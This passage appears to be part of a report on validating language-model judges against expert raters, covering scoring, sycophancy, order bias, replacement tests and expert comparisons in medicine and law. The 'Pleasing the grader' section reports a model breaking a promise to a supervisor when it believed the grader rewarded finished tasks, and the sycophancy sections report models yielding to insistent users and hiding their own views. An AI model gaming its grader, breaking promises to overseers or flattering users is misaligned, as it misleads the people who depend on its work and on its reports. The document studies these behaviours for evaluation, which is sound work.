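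A model judge compared twelve models' answers with a reference list and calculated F1 scores. F1 combines precision (the share of the model's claims that are on the list) and recall (the share of the list that the model found), using the formula 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). The models scored between 0.39 and 0.51. A model can score this low even when it finds the right answer, because listing extra conclusions reduces its precision. Models often listed three to six possible conclusions. A model that lists four, one of them correct, has a precision of 0.25 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 score of 0.4.

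Kierans and colleagues then varied the task with five models, most of them newer.

| Change | Effect on F1 |
|---|---|
| Stating how many premises to find | Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 0.51 to 0.66, and three other models gained about as much |
| Asking for only the likeliest conclusion | GPT-5.1 rose to 0.67, but Gemini 3.1 Pro fell to 0.20 |
| Removing the source passage | Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 0.13 to 0.27, GPT-5.1 also improved, and the Claude models changed little |
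| Explaining what counts as an argument | Three models gained 0.07 to 0.11 when the prompt also named the theory, while Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed flat |

The models didn't need the passage because they already knew these arguments, so the test partly measured recall. Stating the number of premises gives away part of the answer, so the gain from stating it isn't purely an effect of format. Format also doesn't explain every difference between the models, since GPT-5.1 still led by about 0.09 when all five got the same improved instructions and their average rose from 0.51 to 0.58. It is unclear whether 0.58 is a good score, because no philosophers took the test and the judge agreed only moderately with a human marker (a kappa of 0.52).

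Format affects model judges too. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026), ten models classified answers as accurate or inaccurate. More detailed instructions lowered the judges' leniency by 28.9 percentage points, though overall accuracy rarely changed much. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) describes models whose stance on moral dilemmas changes depending on whether the wording is positive or negative.

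The tester should therefore choose a main format in advance, run the same items in two or three others, and report the range of results. Choosing each model's best format afterwards favours scores that were high by chance. Kierans and colleagues give this warning about their own best-case scores of 0.65 to 0.68.

### Agreeing with the user

A *sycophantic* model shifts its answers towards what the user seems to believe. If a tester mentions that she is a two-boxer, the model may match a panel of two-boxers perfectly and then tell a one-boxer the opposite. Testers can check for this by asking each question in three separate conversations, in which the user states no opinion, leans one way, or leans the other.

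Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, measured how much a model's own view and the user's view each influence its replies, using six models and 220 contested questions. They made each model choose a side, then scored its replies from +4 (strongly backing that side) to −4 (strongly backing the other). Suppose a model that favours one-boxing scores +3 when the user leans towards one box and −1 when the user leans towards two. The influence of its own view is the average of the two scores, (3 + (−1)) ÷ 2 = 1, and the influence of the user's view is half the difference between them, (3 − (−1)) ÷ 2 = 2.

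The models differed sharply on public policy. GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.8-27B and Ministral 14B mostly followed the user's view, Grok 4.6 pushed its own, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer 30B gave no verdict in about 88 per cent of replies. All six pushed their own views hardest on moral questions. In 85 per cent of replies that argued against the user's position, the model didn't mention that it had a view of its own. A model can therefore pass a sycophancy check by sticking to its own views, without being a good judge.

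How much the user should influence a model's answer depends on the task. A prediction of what philosophers think, or a mark for an essay, shouldn't depend on the user's opinion, but advice can reasonably depend on the user's values.

A test that asks only one question may also miss the problem. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) used a simulated user to put pressure on eight current models over five messages. The models gave in or flattered the user in 26.2 per cent (Grok 4.6) to 64.4 per cent (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of conversations, and 94 per cent of the failures came after the first reply. The cases were hard because the researchers favoured scenarios in which one of the eight models had already failed. Every model changed its position when the user supplied good evidence, but the models also changed position when the user merely insisted.

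Telling the models to put accuracy first reduced the failure rate from 27.4 to 3.1 per cent for GPT-6 Astra and from 64.4 to 7.4 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. It also made most of the models colder towards users who had shared something painful, which matters if a model is used for counselling but hardly at all if it is used to mark essays.

On contested questions it is harder to tell when a model has given in too easily, since a good argument is a reason to change one's mind. Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, therefore had simulated users take opposite sides of the same topic. If a model ends up agreeing with both users, its answer in effect depends on which user it is talking to. The 38 topics included free will and the existence of God. Across 13 models, the median sycophancy rate was 50 per cent when users asked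 for the model's opinion and 79 per cent when they argued their side instead.

Sycophancy can affect which arguments a model raises as well as its verdict. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,500 people in which a chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported what the user was already inclined to do. But the chatbot's advice still brought people with opposite inclinations closer together, perhaps because they discounted the flattery. That is reassuring about everyday decisions, but a philosopher who wants the best objection to her own paper should present the paper as someone else's.

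### Pleasing the grader

A model may also learn to predict which answer will score well and give that one. This is harder to detect than sycophancy because, when the marking is good, such a model gives the same answers as one that judges well.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models follow the grader or users by changing what the models believed each prefers. They trained two copies of a model on invented articles and reports. One copy learned that the grader prefers a certain style of code and users prefer the opposite, and the other learned the reverse. They then took the rate at which the first copy used that style and subtracted the second copy's rate. A model that follows only users' preferences should produce a negative difference, and one that follows the grader's should produce a positive difference.

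The documents have to describe both the grader's preferences and the users', because a model that learned only the grader's might assume that users share them and adopt the style for the users' sake. Stating the preferences in the prompt would be simpler, but a capable model may not believe them or may realise it is being tested.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) applies the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish the job. A late version broke the promise 87 per cent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finished tasks and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and 9 per cent if it had learned the reverse. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. The gap grew from 16 to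 78 percentage points during training.

The figures come from coding tasks and unreleased versions of one model, so they are weak evidence of how a finished chatbot marks philosophy. But they show that good behaviour in a test can depend on what the model predicts the test will reward. A developer could run the same check with documents about how graders and readers judge philosophical arguments. Someone who can't retrain the model can only run a weaker check, such as mixing the test items into ordinary requests and comparing the answers with those the model gives in an obvious exam.

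### Order and self-preference

A model judge choosing the better of two texts may favour one because of its position. Lukassen and colleagues found that this bias has shrunk. Swapping the order of the texts changed at most 6 in 100 verdicts beyond chance for five judges from 2026, compared with 37 and 21 for two older ones. But emotional language and invented citations still swayed the newer judges about as much as the older ones.

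Order can matter much more when the texts are close in quality. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judges compare summaries of news articles. The longer summary won 74 per cent of the time at first, and 57 per cent once the researchers had made the lengths nearly equal. But the judges then reversed 24 to 53 per cent of their choices when the order changed, usually favouring whichever summary was next to the article. These judges were also older than the newest ones in Lukassen and colleagues' study, so closeness in quality may not explain the whole difference. Letting the judges answer "equal" and prompting them to reflect cut the disagreements between orders by 44 to 65 per cent.

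How often a verdict reverses also depends on how the tester reads it. Some testers save money by looking only at the first word or symbol a judge would produce. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, examined pairs on which the judge would not have begun with a verdict. Taking a verdict from the first word or symbol anyway gave reversals on 89.7 per cent of these pairs, compared with 47.5 per cent when the judge finished its answer.

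Self-preference is harder to measure because a model's own texts may be better. Suppose a judge gives essays by its own model family an average score of 0.7 and other essays 0.6. If experts give them 0.65 and 0.55, the judge scores both groups 0.05 higher than the experts do but shows no self-preference. If experts give both groups 0.6, the judge favours its own family by 0.1.

The evidence is mixed on whether language models favour their own answers when acting as judges. In medicine, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared model judges with a panel of outside models and found that the judges favoured answers from their own family about as much as answers from the same model. Revealing which model wrote each answer changed the bias by only about 8 per cent, so hiding the names gives little protection. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), which used human ratings to allow for differences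 in quality, found no significant favouritism in any of three model families.

A tester can use judges from several developers and have another model rewrite all the texts in one style. An expert should check that the rewriting left the arguments intact. Neither step removes faults the judges share, such as a tendency to overrate bad critiques written by models.

A model can also pass one check and fail another. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a model whose moral verdicts changed with the order of the options in 14.3 per cent of cases before extra training and 6.6 per cent afterwards. The model sided with whoever told the story almost as often after the training (44.0 per cent) as before it (45.3 per cent).

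### A worked order check

Suppose a model reads 100 pairs of essays, picks the better essay in each, and agrees with the experts on 80 pairs. When the tester swaps the order of the essays within each pair, the model picks the other essay in 30 pairs.

On each of those 30 pairs, the judge chose a different essay in each order, so exactly one of its two choices matched the experts'. Its choice stayed the same on the other 70 pairs, so at least 10 of the original 80 agreements, and possibly as many as 30, came from pairs on which it changed its choice.

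| Reversed pairs where the first choice matched the experts | Agreement after the swap | Average of both orders | Agreement in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 85% | 70% |
| 15 | 80% | 80% | 65% |
| 30 | 50% | 65% | 50% |

The tester can conclude that the judge agreed with the experts in both orders on between 50 and 70 per cent of pairs, not 80. The two original figures don't show where in that range the judge falls, or whether agreement rose or fell after the swap. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (Shaik, Villuri and Doboli, 2026), four small models' first choices were right on 47 to 51 per cent of the pairs they reversed. A similar result for this judge would put it near the middle row, but the tester doesn't need to assume this, because they have the second set of choices and can count the pairs on which the judge agreed with the experts both times.

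The bottom row could arise if the experts' favourite always came first in the 30 pairs and the judge chose the first essay whenever it was unsure. Lukassen and colleagues found that an existing set of test questions always put the better answer first, which would make such a judge look accurate, so they shuffled the order.

Thirty reversals don't prove that order caused all 30, either. If repeating the first order changes 4 choices, the excess is 26 points. For the middle row, a full report might read:

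*The judge chose the experts' essay in both orders on 65 per cent of pairs and the other essay in both orders on 5 per cent. It reversed its choice on 30 per cent, picking the first essay both times on 24 per cent and the second on 6 per cent. Repeating the same order changed 4 per cent of choices.*

If the judge may also answer "equal", the report should list the pairs it called equal in only one order separately from those it called equal in both. A user could then accept the judge's 70 stable choices, of which 65 (93 per cent) match the experts', and send the other 30 pairs to a person. Quoting only the 93 per cent would hide the 30 pairs on which the judge made no stable choice.

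The experts should go through the same checks as the judge. Philosophers' verdicts on trolley cases also depend on the order in which they see them, and Lukassen and colleagues cite evidence that fake references and rich formatting sway people as well as models. If the experts all read the essays in the judge's first order, some of the 80 per cent agreement could come from a shared preference for whichever essay came first. Half the experts should read the essays in one order and half in the other, and some should judge the same pairs again weeks later with the order swapped. If they also reverse about 30 per cent of their choices, sending them the judge's undecided pairs may not resolve many of them.

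## Deciding statistically whether a model may replace an expert rater

A model judge can pass all these checks and still mark worse than the expert it would replace. Correlation and kappa don't show whether it does, because no particular value of either means that a model is good enough. The best possible correlation depends on how closely the experts agree, and kappa among the experts doesn't compare the model with any of them. A *replacement test* is a statistical procedure for deciding whether the model marks as well as one more expert would.

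### Leaving one expert out

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed leaving out each expert in turn and checking whether the model's ratings or that expert's are closer to those of the remaining experts. Suppose experts A, B and C and a model all mark the same essays. The tester sets A's marks aside and averages B's and C's marks for each essay. If that average is 6 for an essay that A gave 8 and the model gave 5, the model is closer, so the essay counts in the model's favour.

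Each essay then gets a score *d*, which is −1 if the model is closer, 1 if A is closer and 0 if they tie. With *n* essays, an average score of *d̄* and a standard deviation of *s*, the test statistic is

*t* = (*d̄* − ε) ÷ (*s* ÷ √*n*)

where ε is a tolerance that the tester chooses in advance. If *t* is far enough below zero, the model beats A. The tester then repeats the comparison for B and C.

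The published formula measures the typical distance (the root mean square) from each remaining expert, not the distance from their average. Both give the same winner, because the mean squared distance from a set of marks equals the squared distance from their average plus their variance. When experts choose between categories, such as "valid" and "invalid", the test uses the share of the remaining experts who gave the same answer.

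Running several tests raises the chance of at least one false win, so Calderon and colleagues apply the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction. The tester sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and compares the *i*th with

(*i* ÷ *m*) × 0.05 ÷ (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*m*)

With three experts, the thresholds are 0.009, 0.018 and 0.027. The tester finds the largest p-value that meets its threshold, and counts it and all smaller p-values as wins. The *winning rate* is the number of wins divided by the number of experts, and the model passes if it is at least 0.5.

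A model can therefore pass against three experts by beating two of them. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026), for example, one model judge beat two of three graduate students on 50 items and another beat all three. Both passed, but the test did not show that the first could match the third student.

### The tolerance

The tolerance makes this a *non-inferiority* test, in which the model may be worse than the expert, but not by more than a margin fixed in advance. Calderon and colleagues justify the margin by cost, since a slightly worse model may still be the sensible choice if it is far cheaper. They suggest an ε of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled raters such as trained students, and 0.1 for crowd workers.

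An ε of 0.2 is generous. If there are no ties, a model can pass with any true share of wins above 40 per cent. On 500 essays, a model that came closer than each of three experts only 45 per cent of the time would pass. The choice of ε can also decide the result. When Calderon and colleagues tested four models on ten datasets, the models passed almost everywhere with an ε above 0.3 and failed almost everywhere with an ε below 0.05.

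The cost argument suits tasks like labelling large numbers of restaurant reviews, but it is weaker where experts are expensive because their mistakes do harm. In those fields, the suggested values of ε give the model the most leeway even though errors matter most there. Calderon and colleagues do say that the choice of ε should also reflect how serious mistakes would be. A tester choosing a judge for medical ethics cases could reasonably set ε to 0.

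The test needs at least three experts and 30 items. In most of Calderon and colleagues' datasets, 50 to 100 items were enough when ε was 0.2, but an ε of 0.1 typically required 100 to 150. Each expert must also rate enough items individually. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) had 288 raters, but each judged only ten pairs of texts, so the winning rate was uninformative.

### Fifty law-exam answers

In *LEXAM*, Fan, Ni and colleagues (2025) applied the test in law with no tolerance. Their LEXam benchmark contains 7,537 questions from 340 exams at the University of Zurich. Models answer the open questions, and a judge made up of three other models, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-32B, compares the answers with the professors' solutions and gives the lowest of the three models' marks. Three legal experts each spent about ten hours marking 50 of the answers from 0 to 10.

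| Expert left out | Judge closer | Expert closer | p-value | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 14 | 0.001 | 0.018 |
| 2 | 34 | 16 | 0.005 | 0.027 |
| 3 | 37 | 13 | less than 0.001 | 0.009 |

For the first expert, *d̄* is (14 − 36) ÷ 50 = −0.44 and *s* is 0.91, so *t* is −0.44 ÷ (0.91 ÷ √50), or −3.4. All three p-values meet their thresholds, so the winning rate is 1.

The experts' marks had an average correlation with each other of 0.70. Their average weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalises large differences more than small ones, was 0.49. Two experts marking the same answer differed by 1.95 points on average. Kappa may be lower than the correlation because some experts were stricter than others, which does not affect correlation.

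The judge won 71 per cent of the comparisons overall, about as many as a perfect judge would win if the experts' errors were independent, normally distributed and equally large. Under those assumptions, a perfect judge, whose marks were exactly what the experts have in common, would beat each of three experts on 1/2 + arcsin(1/√3) ÷ π of the items, or about 70 per cent. Another equally good expert would win half the time.

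This result is suspiciously good. One reason may be ties. A judge and an expert who both mark out of 10 will sometimes give the same mark, yet the wins in each row add up to 50. If Fan and colleagues credited ties to the judge, its lead was smaller than it looks. If ten of the 36 wins were ties, for instance, the first p-value would be about 0.03. They also tried twelve judges on these 50 answers and chose the cheapest combination that beat all three experts, so some of its success may be luck. But four other judges also beat all three experts, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole result.

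Taking the lowest mark probably helped by correcting leniency, since GPT-4o marked 1.19 points above the human average. DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-32B beat none of the experts when used alone.

The experts co-wrote the paper and, like the judge, marked answers against a professor's solution. The result therefore supports using the judge to compare an answer with a solution, but doesn't show that the judge could assess a legal argument without one. It also covers only answers written by models. When Fan and colleagues tested the judge on answers written by people, its marks were further from the experts' marks, so a law school couldn't rely on this result to justify using the judge to mark its students.

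Fan and colleagues also ran programs that gave every answer the same mark. None passed, but in 51 per cent of comparisons the program that always gave 3 out of 10 came at least as close to the remaining experts as the omitted expert did. If it kept up that rate against each expert on 100 answers, without ties, it would pass at the recommended ε of 0.2.

### A model that always takes the middle

A constant mark does so well because the test favours marks in the middle. Suppose three experts give an argument marks of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and the model gives it 0.5.

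| Expert left out | Average of the other two | Expert's distance | Model's distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.15 |

The model beats two of the experts and ties with the third. If each expert instead gives the middle rating on a third of the items, the model comes closer than each expert on two-thirds of the items and ties on the rest. With 50 items, it then beats all three easily, even with no tolerance. Yet someone who consulted the model three times would get 0.5 each time and would not learn, as they would from consulting the three experts, that the experts disagree about the argument.

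Calderon and colleagues prove that, for numerical ratings, a model that always gives the experts' average is at least as close to the remaining experts as the omitted expert is on every item. For categories, the same is true of a model that always gives the majority's answer. They call such a model the optimal judge, which is reasonable if the experts' differences are noise, as they might be when people count the colours in a photograph of a mole.

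In philosophy, differences between experts' ratings may reflect settled convictions. In the earlier example, where two experts rate an argument for one-boxing 5 out of 5 and two rate it 1, a model that rates it 3 beats all four because it is closer than each expert to the average of the other three. If we leave out an expert who gave 5, the others average 2.33, so the model is 0.67 away and the expert 2.67. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving extra weight to minority opinions in subjective tasks such as detecting hate speech, but the tester then has to decide which minorities deserve it.

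The test has a similar weakness when one answer dominates. Experts gave 89 per cent of the news summaries in one dataset full marks for consistency with the article, and Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that a program giving every summary full marks would pass. They propose giving more weight to items with rare answers. A tester would need this weighting for a panel that accepts nine objections in ten, because otherwise a model could pass by accepting every objection.

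The size of an error doesn't affect the result either. A judge that is 0.02 closer than the expert on 36 essays and 0.9 further away on the other 14 gets the same result as one that is only slightly further away on those 14. Claude Opus 4's mark of 0.9 for the worthless critique of the Aunt Dahlia argument would count as only one lost item.

The test can therefore certify a model for only one of the three jobs a stand-in might do, which is rating, and only in the sense that the model's mark may replace a typical expert's on similar items. The tester has to check each quality separately. In Calderon and colleagues' study, the models rating photographs of skin lesions passed on colour but struggled with shape, and a model judging arguments might likewise pass on clarity and fail on strength. A model may pass without being able to predict how experts divide, so a pass shows at most that it can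 find the centre of expert opinion. A pass also gives no support to the model's verdicts, because the experts closest to the centre may be wrong.

### Mixed panels

Asking all the experts to mark the same essays is often impractical. In *ALTRA-TEST* (November 2026), Omar, Dror and colleagues introduced a test of whether a model may replace an expert rater. It allows different experts to rate different items, as long as each item has at least three human ratings, and it doesn't require a record of who gave which rating.

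The test (AltRA-Test for short) compares all-human panels with panels that include the model. A computer draws a random sample of items, with repeats allowed, and three human ratings for each. It calculates the experts' agreement, usually as Krippendorff's alpha, then replaces one rating per item with the model's and calculates agreement again. It repeats this process several hundred times to see how much the result depends on the sample.

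If *R*ₕ is the alpha of the human panel and *R*ₘ that of the mixed one, the margin for panels of three is

ε = *c* × (1 − *R*ₕ)

with a recommended *c* of 0.1, so the model may increase the experts' disagreement by at most a tenth. For example, if the experts' alpha is 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40 and the margin is 0.04. The model passes if *R*ₘ − *R*ₕ + ε is above zero in at least 95 per cent of the samples. In this example, that roughly means that the mixed panel's alpha must be reliably above 0.56. For larger panels, the margin shrinks in proportion, since replacing one rating in ten changes less than replacing one in three.

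The margin grows as the experts agree less, so a useless model could pass if the experts hardly agree. Omar and colleagues found in simulations that a model answering at random began to pass when the experts' alpha was below 0.1. They therefore advise against using the test unless alpha is at least 0.2, and recommend about 100 items.

In the main simulations, every item had a true label, and the simulated experts and models made random errors at set rates. Of the models that were more accurate than the experts, 88 per cent passed with 100 items and 98 per cent with 200. At every sample size tested, fewer than 5 per cent of the less accurate models passed. When the two tests had equal rates of false passes, AltRA-Test accepted more of the better models than the Alternative Annotator Test did, probably because AltRA-Test pools all the ratings instead of splitting them by expert.

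Results were similar on one set of photographs with known labels, where Omar and colleagues tried 45 combinations of model and prompting method. Nine combinations were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of those passed. None of the other 36 did. But these questions have checkable answers, so neither result shows that a model that passes judges philosophical arguments better than the experts do.

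Passing depends heavily on the task. Across 20 datasets, models passed in 35 per cent of the 201 combinations of model and dataset when they reasoned step by step, and in 47 per cent when each used its best prompting method. On moral judgements of real-life anecdotes, replacing one of three human ratings with Gemini 3.1 Pro's raised alpha from 0.38 to 0.45, while replacing it with Qwen3-14B's lowered alpha to 0.10. No model passed on a dataset about how persuasive arguments are. The human ratings there had an alpha of 0.31, and no model's mixed panel exceeded 0.18 when the models reasoned step by step. That failure is a reason to doubt that models can judge arguments well, although persuasiveness isn't the same as quality.

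### Does AltRA-Test share the blind spot?

AltRA-Test has the same weakness, as Omar and colleagues acknowledge. It limits how far the model may lower agreement but not how far it may raise it, and a model that always gives the middle rating raises it. Suppose the experts' ratings are always 0.15 apart, such as 0.35, 0.50 and 0.65, and the middle rating varies evenly from 0.15 to 0.85 across items. The experts' alpha is about 0.60. Replacing one randomly chosen rating per item with the middle one raises alpha to about 0.75, so the model passes comfortably.

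The recommended minimum alpha of 0.2 would exclude the more extreme example. If the ratings on every item are 0.3 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, such as 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, alpha can't be much above 0.1. The rule therefore excludes a panel that disagrees about nearly everything, but not one with smaller disagreements that are still real.

Omar and colleagues offer two variants for studies in which disagreement matters. One is an *equivalence* test, which also fails a model if it raises agreement by more than the margin. This would fail a model that takes the middle position, but also one that shares the experts' common view and merely makes fewer careless mistakes. Some experts would have to rate the items twice to show whether the model has removed careless errors or real differences of opinion. The equivalence test also needs more data. In simulations, a model exactly as noisy as the experts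 passed only 36 per cent of the time with 200 items, and 52 per cent with 300.

The other variant runs the test separately within each group of raters. Omar and colleagues did this with ratings of how safe chatbot conversations were, using 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race. Four models passed with all the raters pooled, but only Gemma-3-12B passed in every group. The other three failed narrowly among Latinx raters, but with 13 tests a few narrow failures could be chance. For essays on Newcomb's problem, the obvious groups are one-boxers and two-boxers. Each group would need at least three ratings per essay, but a model that always scored essays midway between the two camps would have much more trouble passing in both.

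Like any comparison with a panel, neither replacement test can detect a mistake that the model shares with the experts.

### A fuller procedure

A tester who wants to replace some expert marking could combine a replacement test with checks on spread and on serious errors.

1. *Fix the choices in advance.* Before seeing any results, the tester writes down the panel, the qualities to mark and the tolerance. If there are several candidate judges or prompts, the tester picks one using a separate set of essays, so that the final test doesn't reward luck.

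2. *Collect the marks.* At least three experts independently mark each of about 100 essays, and some mark a sample again weeks later. The tester reports their agreement, and stops if alpha is below 0.2, because there is then too little common judgement for a model to reproduce.

3. *Run the replacement test on each quality.* If the same experts marked everything, the Alternative Annotator Test shows which of them the model matches. Otherwise the tester uses AltRA-Test. In either case a program that gives every essay the same mark should go through the same test. If it passes too, the tolerance is too generous or the marks are too lopsided.

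4. *Test the spread of the marks.* The model's marks should vary from essay to essay nearly as much as an expert's do. Some shrinkage is no fault, since a perfect judge's marks lack the experts' noise. If the experts correlate at 0.70, its standard deviation would be √0.70, or 84 per cent, of theirs. If users also need to know where experts disagree, the tester asks the model what marks three different experts would give each essay, and divides the average variance of those predictions by that of the real marks. A reasonable requirement is that the 95 per cent interval for this ratio lies between two-thirds and one and a half. A model that predicts 0.5 three times for every essay would score 0 and fail.

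5. *Read the worst errors.* The tester takes the ten essays on which the model is furthest from the panel's average, and the ten on which a single expert is furthest from the others. Another expert reads all 20 without knowing which marks came from the model, and says whether each mark is defensible. The tester should decide beforehand what would rule the model out, such as high marks for an objection to something the essay never claimed.

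The last step can miss rare errors. A model that makes no disqualifying error on 100 essays could still have a true error rate as high as about 3 per cent, since a model with that rate would get through 100 essays without one about 5 per cent of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰). At that rate it would make around 300 such errors on 10,000 essays, so someone should keep reading samples of the model's marks after it replaces the expert.

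## What comparisons with experts show in medicine, law, forecasting and research

In some fields, a tester can check whether the experts were right. A biopsy can confirm or refute a diagnosis, an election settles a forecast of its winner, and an experiment shows whether a method works. A model can then score well by being right where the experts were wrong, which is impossible when a panel of philosophers is the only standard. But many studies in these fields measure only agreement with experts, so it matters what each study counts as a correct answer.

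### Forecasting

Once the outcome of an event is known, a tester can score everyone's forecasts without asking an expert. The usual measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a panel gives each of ten events a 70 per cent chance, a model gives each a 90 per cent chance, and nine of them happen. The panel's average score is 0.9 × 0.3² + 0.1 × 0.7² = 0.13, and the model's is 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09. The model forecast better than the panel even though it differed from the panel by 20 percentage points on every event.

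Experts can also agree and be wrong. In 2026 researchers tested whether AI agents (models that work through a task by themselves, running programs and reading the results) could do AI research. According to a digest by MINT Research, nine out of eleven coauthors predicted beforehand that the agents would get stuck in loops of engineering errors, which never happened. A model that had reproduced the majority's forecast would have matched the panel and shared its mistake. The median coauthor also gave a 30 per cent chance that a paper by the agents would earn at least a weak acceptance, and neither paper did. That one outcome can't show that 30 per cent was the right figure, since it would have been just as compatible with 5 per cent, so a proper test of forecasting needs many questions.

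*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether models could predict the results of machine-learning experiments, using 1,173 cases. In each case, a model was given a description of an experiment and the scores of earlier experiments in the same project, and had to predict the new score. The paper divided the model's error by the typical change from one score to the next, so a forecast that was off by 1 point in a project where scores usually moved by 2 had an error of 0.5. Repeating the last score gave an average error of 0.61. Even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.21, because the same experiment gives slightly different results each time. Models have closed about half of that gap, with an error of around 0.41.

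Jaffe and Sherburn give no human score for this task. Models beat the experts in the neuroscience test described earlier, but choosing a study's real result from two written versions is easier than estimating the probability of an event that nobody has described yet.

### Medicine

The best-known comparison with doctors is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, 262 doctors helped to create its 5,000 realistic scenarios, which cover 26 specialties and 49 languages and have 48,000 marking criteria. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 marks the answers, and OpenAI found that its marks agreed with doctors' about as closely as doctors agree with each other. GPT-4.1 and o3, another OpenAI model, scored higher than doctors who wrote answers without help. Doctors who started from a model's answer could improve the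 older models' answers but not the newer ones'.

Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) introduced a harder successor, HealthBench Professional, with a stronger human baseline of doctors who worked in the relevant specialty, had unlimited time and could search the web. GPT-5.4, running in a version of ChatGPT for clinicians, still outscored them. Corti's *Symphony outperforms OpenAI on HealthBench*, which advertises a rival product, adds that the test has 525 tasks and that at least three doctors wrote and reviewed the criteria for each response. About a third of the tasks were deliberate attempts to make a model fail. OpenAI made both the test and the winning system, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

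When several doctors pool their criteria, a doctor answering alone is likely to lose to a model on them. Suppose ten points are relevant to a case, and each doctor thinks of each point 60 per cent of the time. Three doctors writing criteria together will miss a point only if all three overlook it, which happens 6 per cent of the time (0.4³), so their list will have nine or ten points. A fourth doctor who answers the question alone will still cover only about 60 per cent of the list. A model that mentions everything relevant will cover all of it, even if its judgement about the patient is no better than the fourth doctor's.

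A high score therefore shows that an answer contains what a group of doctors thinks it should. It doesn't show that patients would do better, because the benchmark doesn't follow anyone's treatment. A tester could check whether a diagnosis is correct by using old cases in which a biopsy later established the disease. Suppose a panel of doctors was right in 80 out of 100 such cases, and a model agreed with the panel in 75. With that same level of agreement, the model could have been right in as many as 95 cases, if it corrected all 20 of the panel's mistakes, or in as few as 55, if it repeated them all.

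Doctors make both diagnoses and treatment decisions, but treatment decisions are harder to check. Whether to operate on a frail 85-year-old with a slow-growing tumour depends partly on what the patient cares about, and afterwards no one can see how the other choice would have turned out. A model's advice on such a decision is closer to an ethicist's verdict than to a diagnosis.

### Other professional work

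Researchers often use blind comparisons for tasks such as writing a financial report or a legal memo. In OpenAI's GDPval, for example, experienced professionals compare a model's work with another professional's without knowing which is which. Blinding matters because people choose differently when they can see who wrote something, as the experiment with advice from "The Ethicist" showed. But people can prefer one piece of work without checking whether it is correct. An accountant may prefer the clearer of two reports without redoing the sums in either.

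Repeatedly asking professionals is also expensive, so testers have begun to replace them with models. MINT Research reports that GDPval-AA v2, the version used by the company Artificial Analysis, relies on a rotating panel of leading models as judges. Its scores therefore reflect models' ratings of models' work, and models tend to be lenient judges. Testers could check how much this matters by planting a serious mistake in half of the reports. If the judges, human or model, rate those reports as highly as the rest, their preferences are a poor measure of accuracy.

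### Judges and models on the same case

Judges are supposed to apply statutes and precedents, so law has a standard of correctness that doesn't depend on a vote. In two recent experiments, models given the same materials as real judges followed the law more strictly than the judges did.

Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, repeated with GPT-4o an experiment in which 31 US federal judges had decided an appeal based on a real war-crimes case. The defendant was a military chief whom the lower court had convicted of aiding crimes against civilians. Half of the judges received a precedent supporting the conviction, and half received one supporting reversal. In some versions the defendant regretted the war and worked for reconciliation afterwards, while in others he mocked the tribunal and showed no remorse. His attitude had no legal bearing on the appeal, but it influenced the judges, who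 gave the precedent little weight. Law students who took the same test mostly followed the precedent and set aside the defendant's attitude. GPT-4o did the same, even when prompted to decide as a federal judge would.

A war-crimes appeal is not typical of a judge's work, so Posner and Saran next tested GPT-5 on a car accident case in *Silicon Formalism* (2026). Klerman and Spamann had given the same case to 61 federal judges in 2017 and 2018. A passenger suffered $750,000 worth of pain, disfigurement and similar harm. Under Nebraska law she could recover all of it, but Kansas at the time capped such damages at $250,000. The judges had to decide which state's law applied.

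Some of the judges had to imagine that they sat in Wyoming, where courts apply the law of the state where the accident happened. The others had to imagine that they sat in South Dakota, where courts follow a looser standard and apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann took that to mean the state where both people lived. They also varied where the accident happened and which party deserved more sympathy, which made eight versions. On their definition, the judges followed the law 52 per cent of the time, while GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro each followed it in all 200 runs.

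GPT-5 made no mistakes by the experiment's own standard, but it would have failed a test that scored it by agreement with the judges. It would have matched a typical judge 52 per cent of the time, barely more often than a coin flip would.

The judges' departures from the law weren't random, however. Averaging the results for sympathetic plaintiffs and sympathetic defendants gives the following rates.

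| Judges who followed the law | Law requires full damages | Law requires the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Wyoming's rule | 88% | 67% |
| South Dakota's standard | about 65% | 26% |

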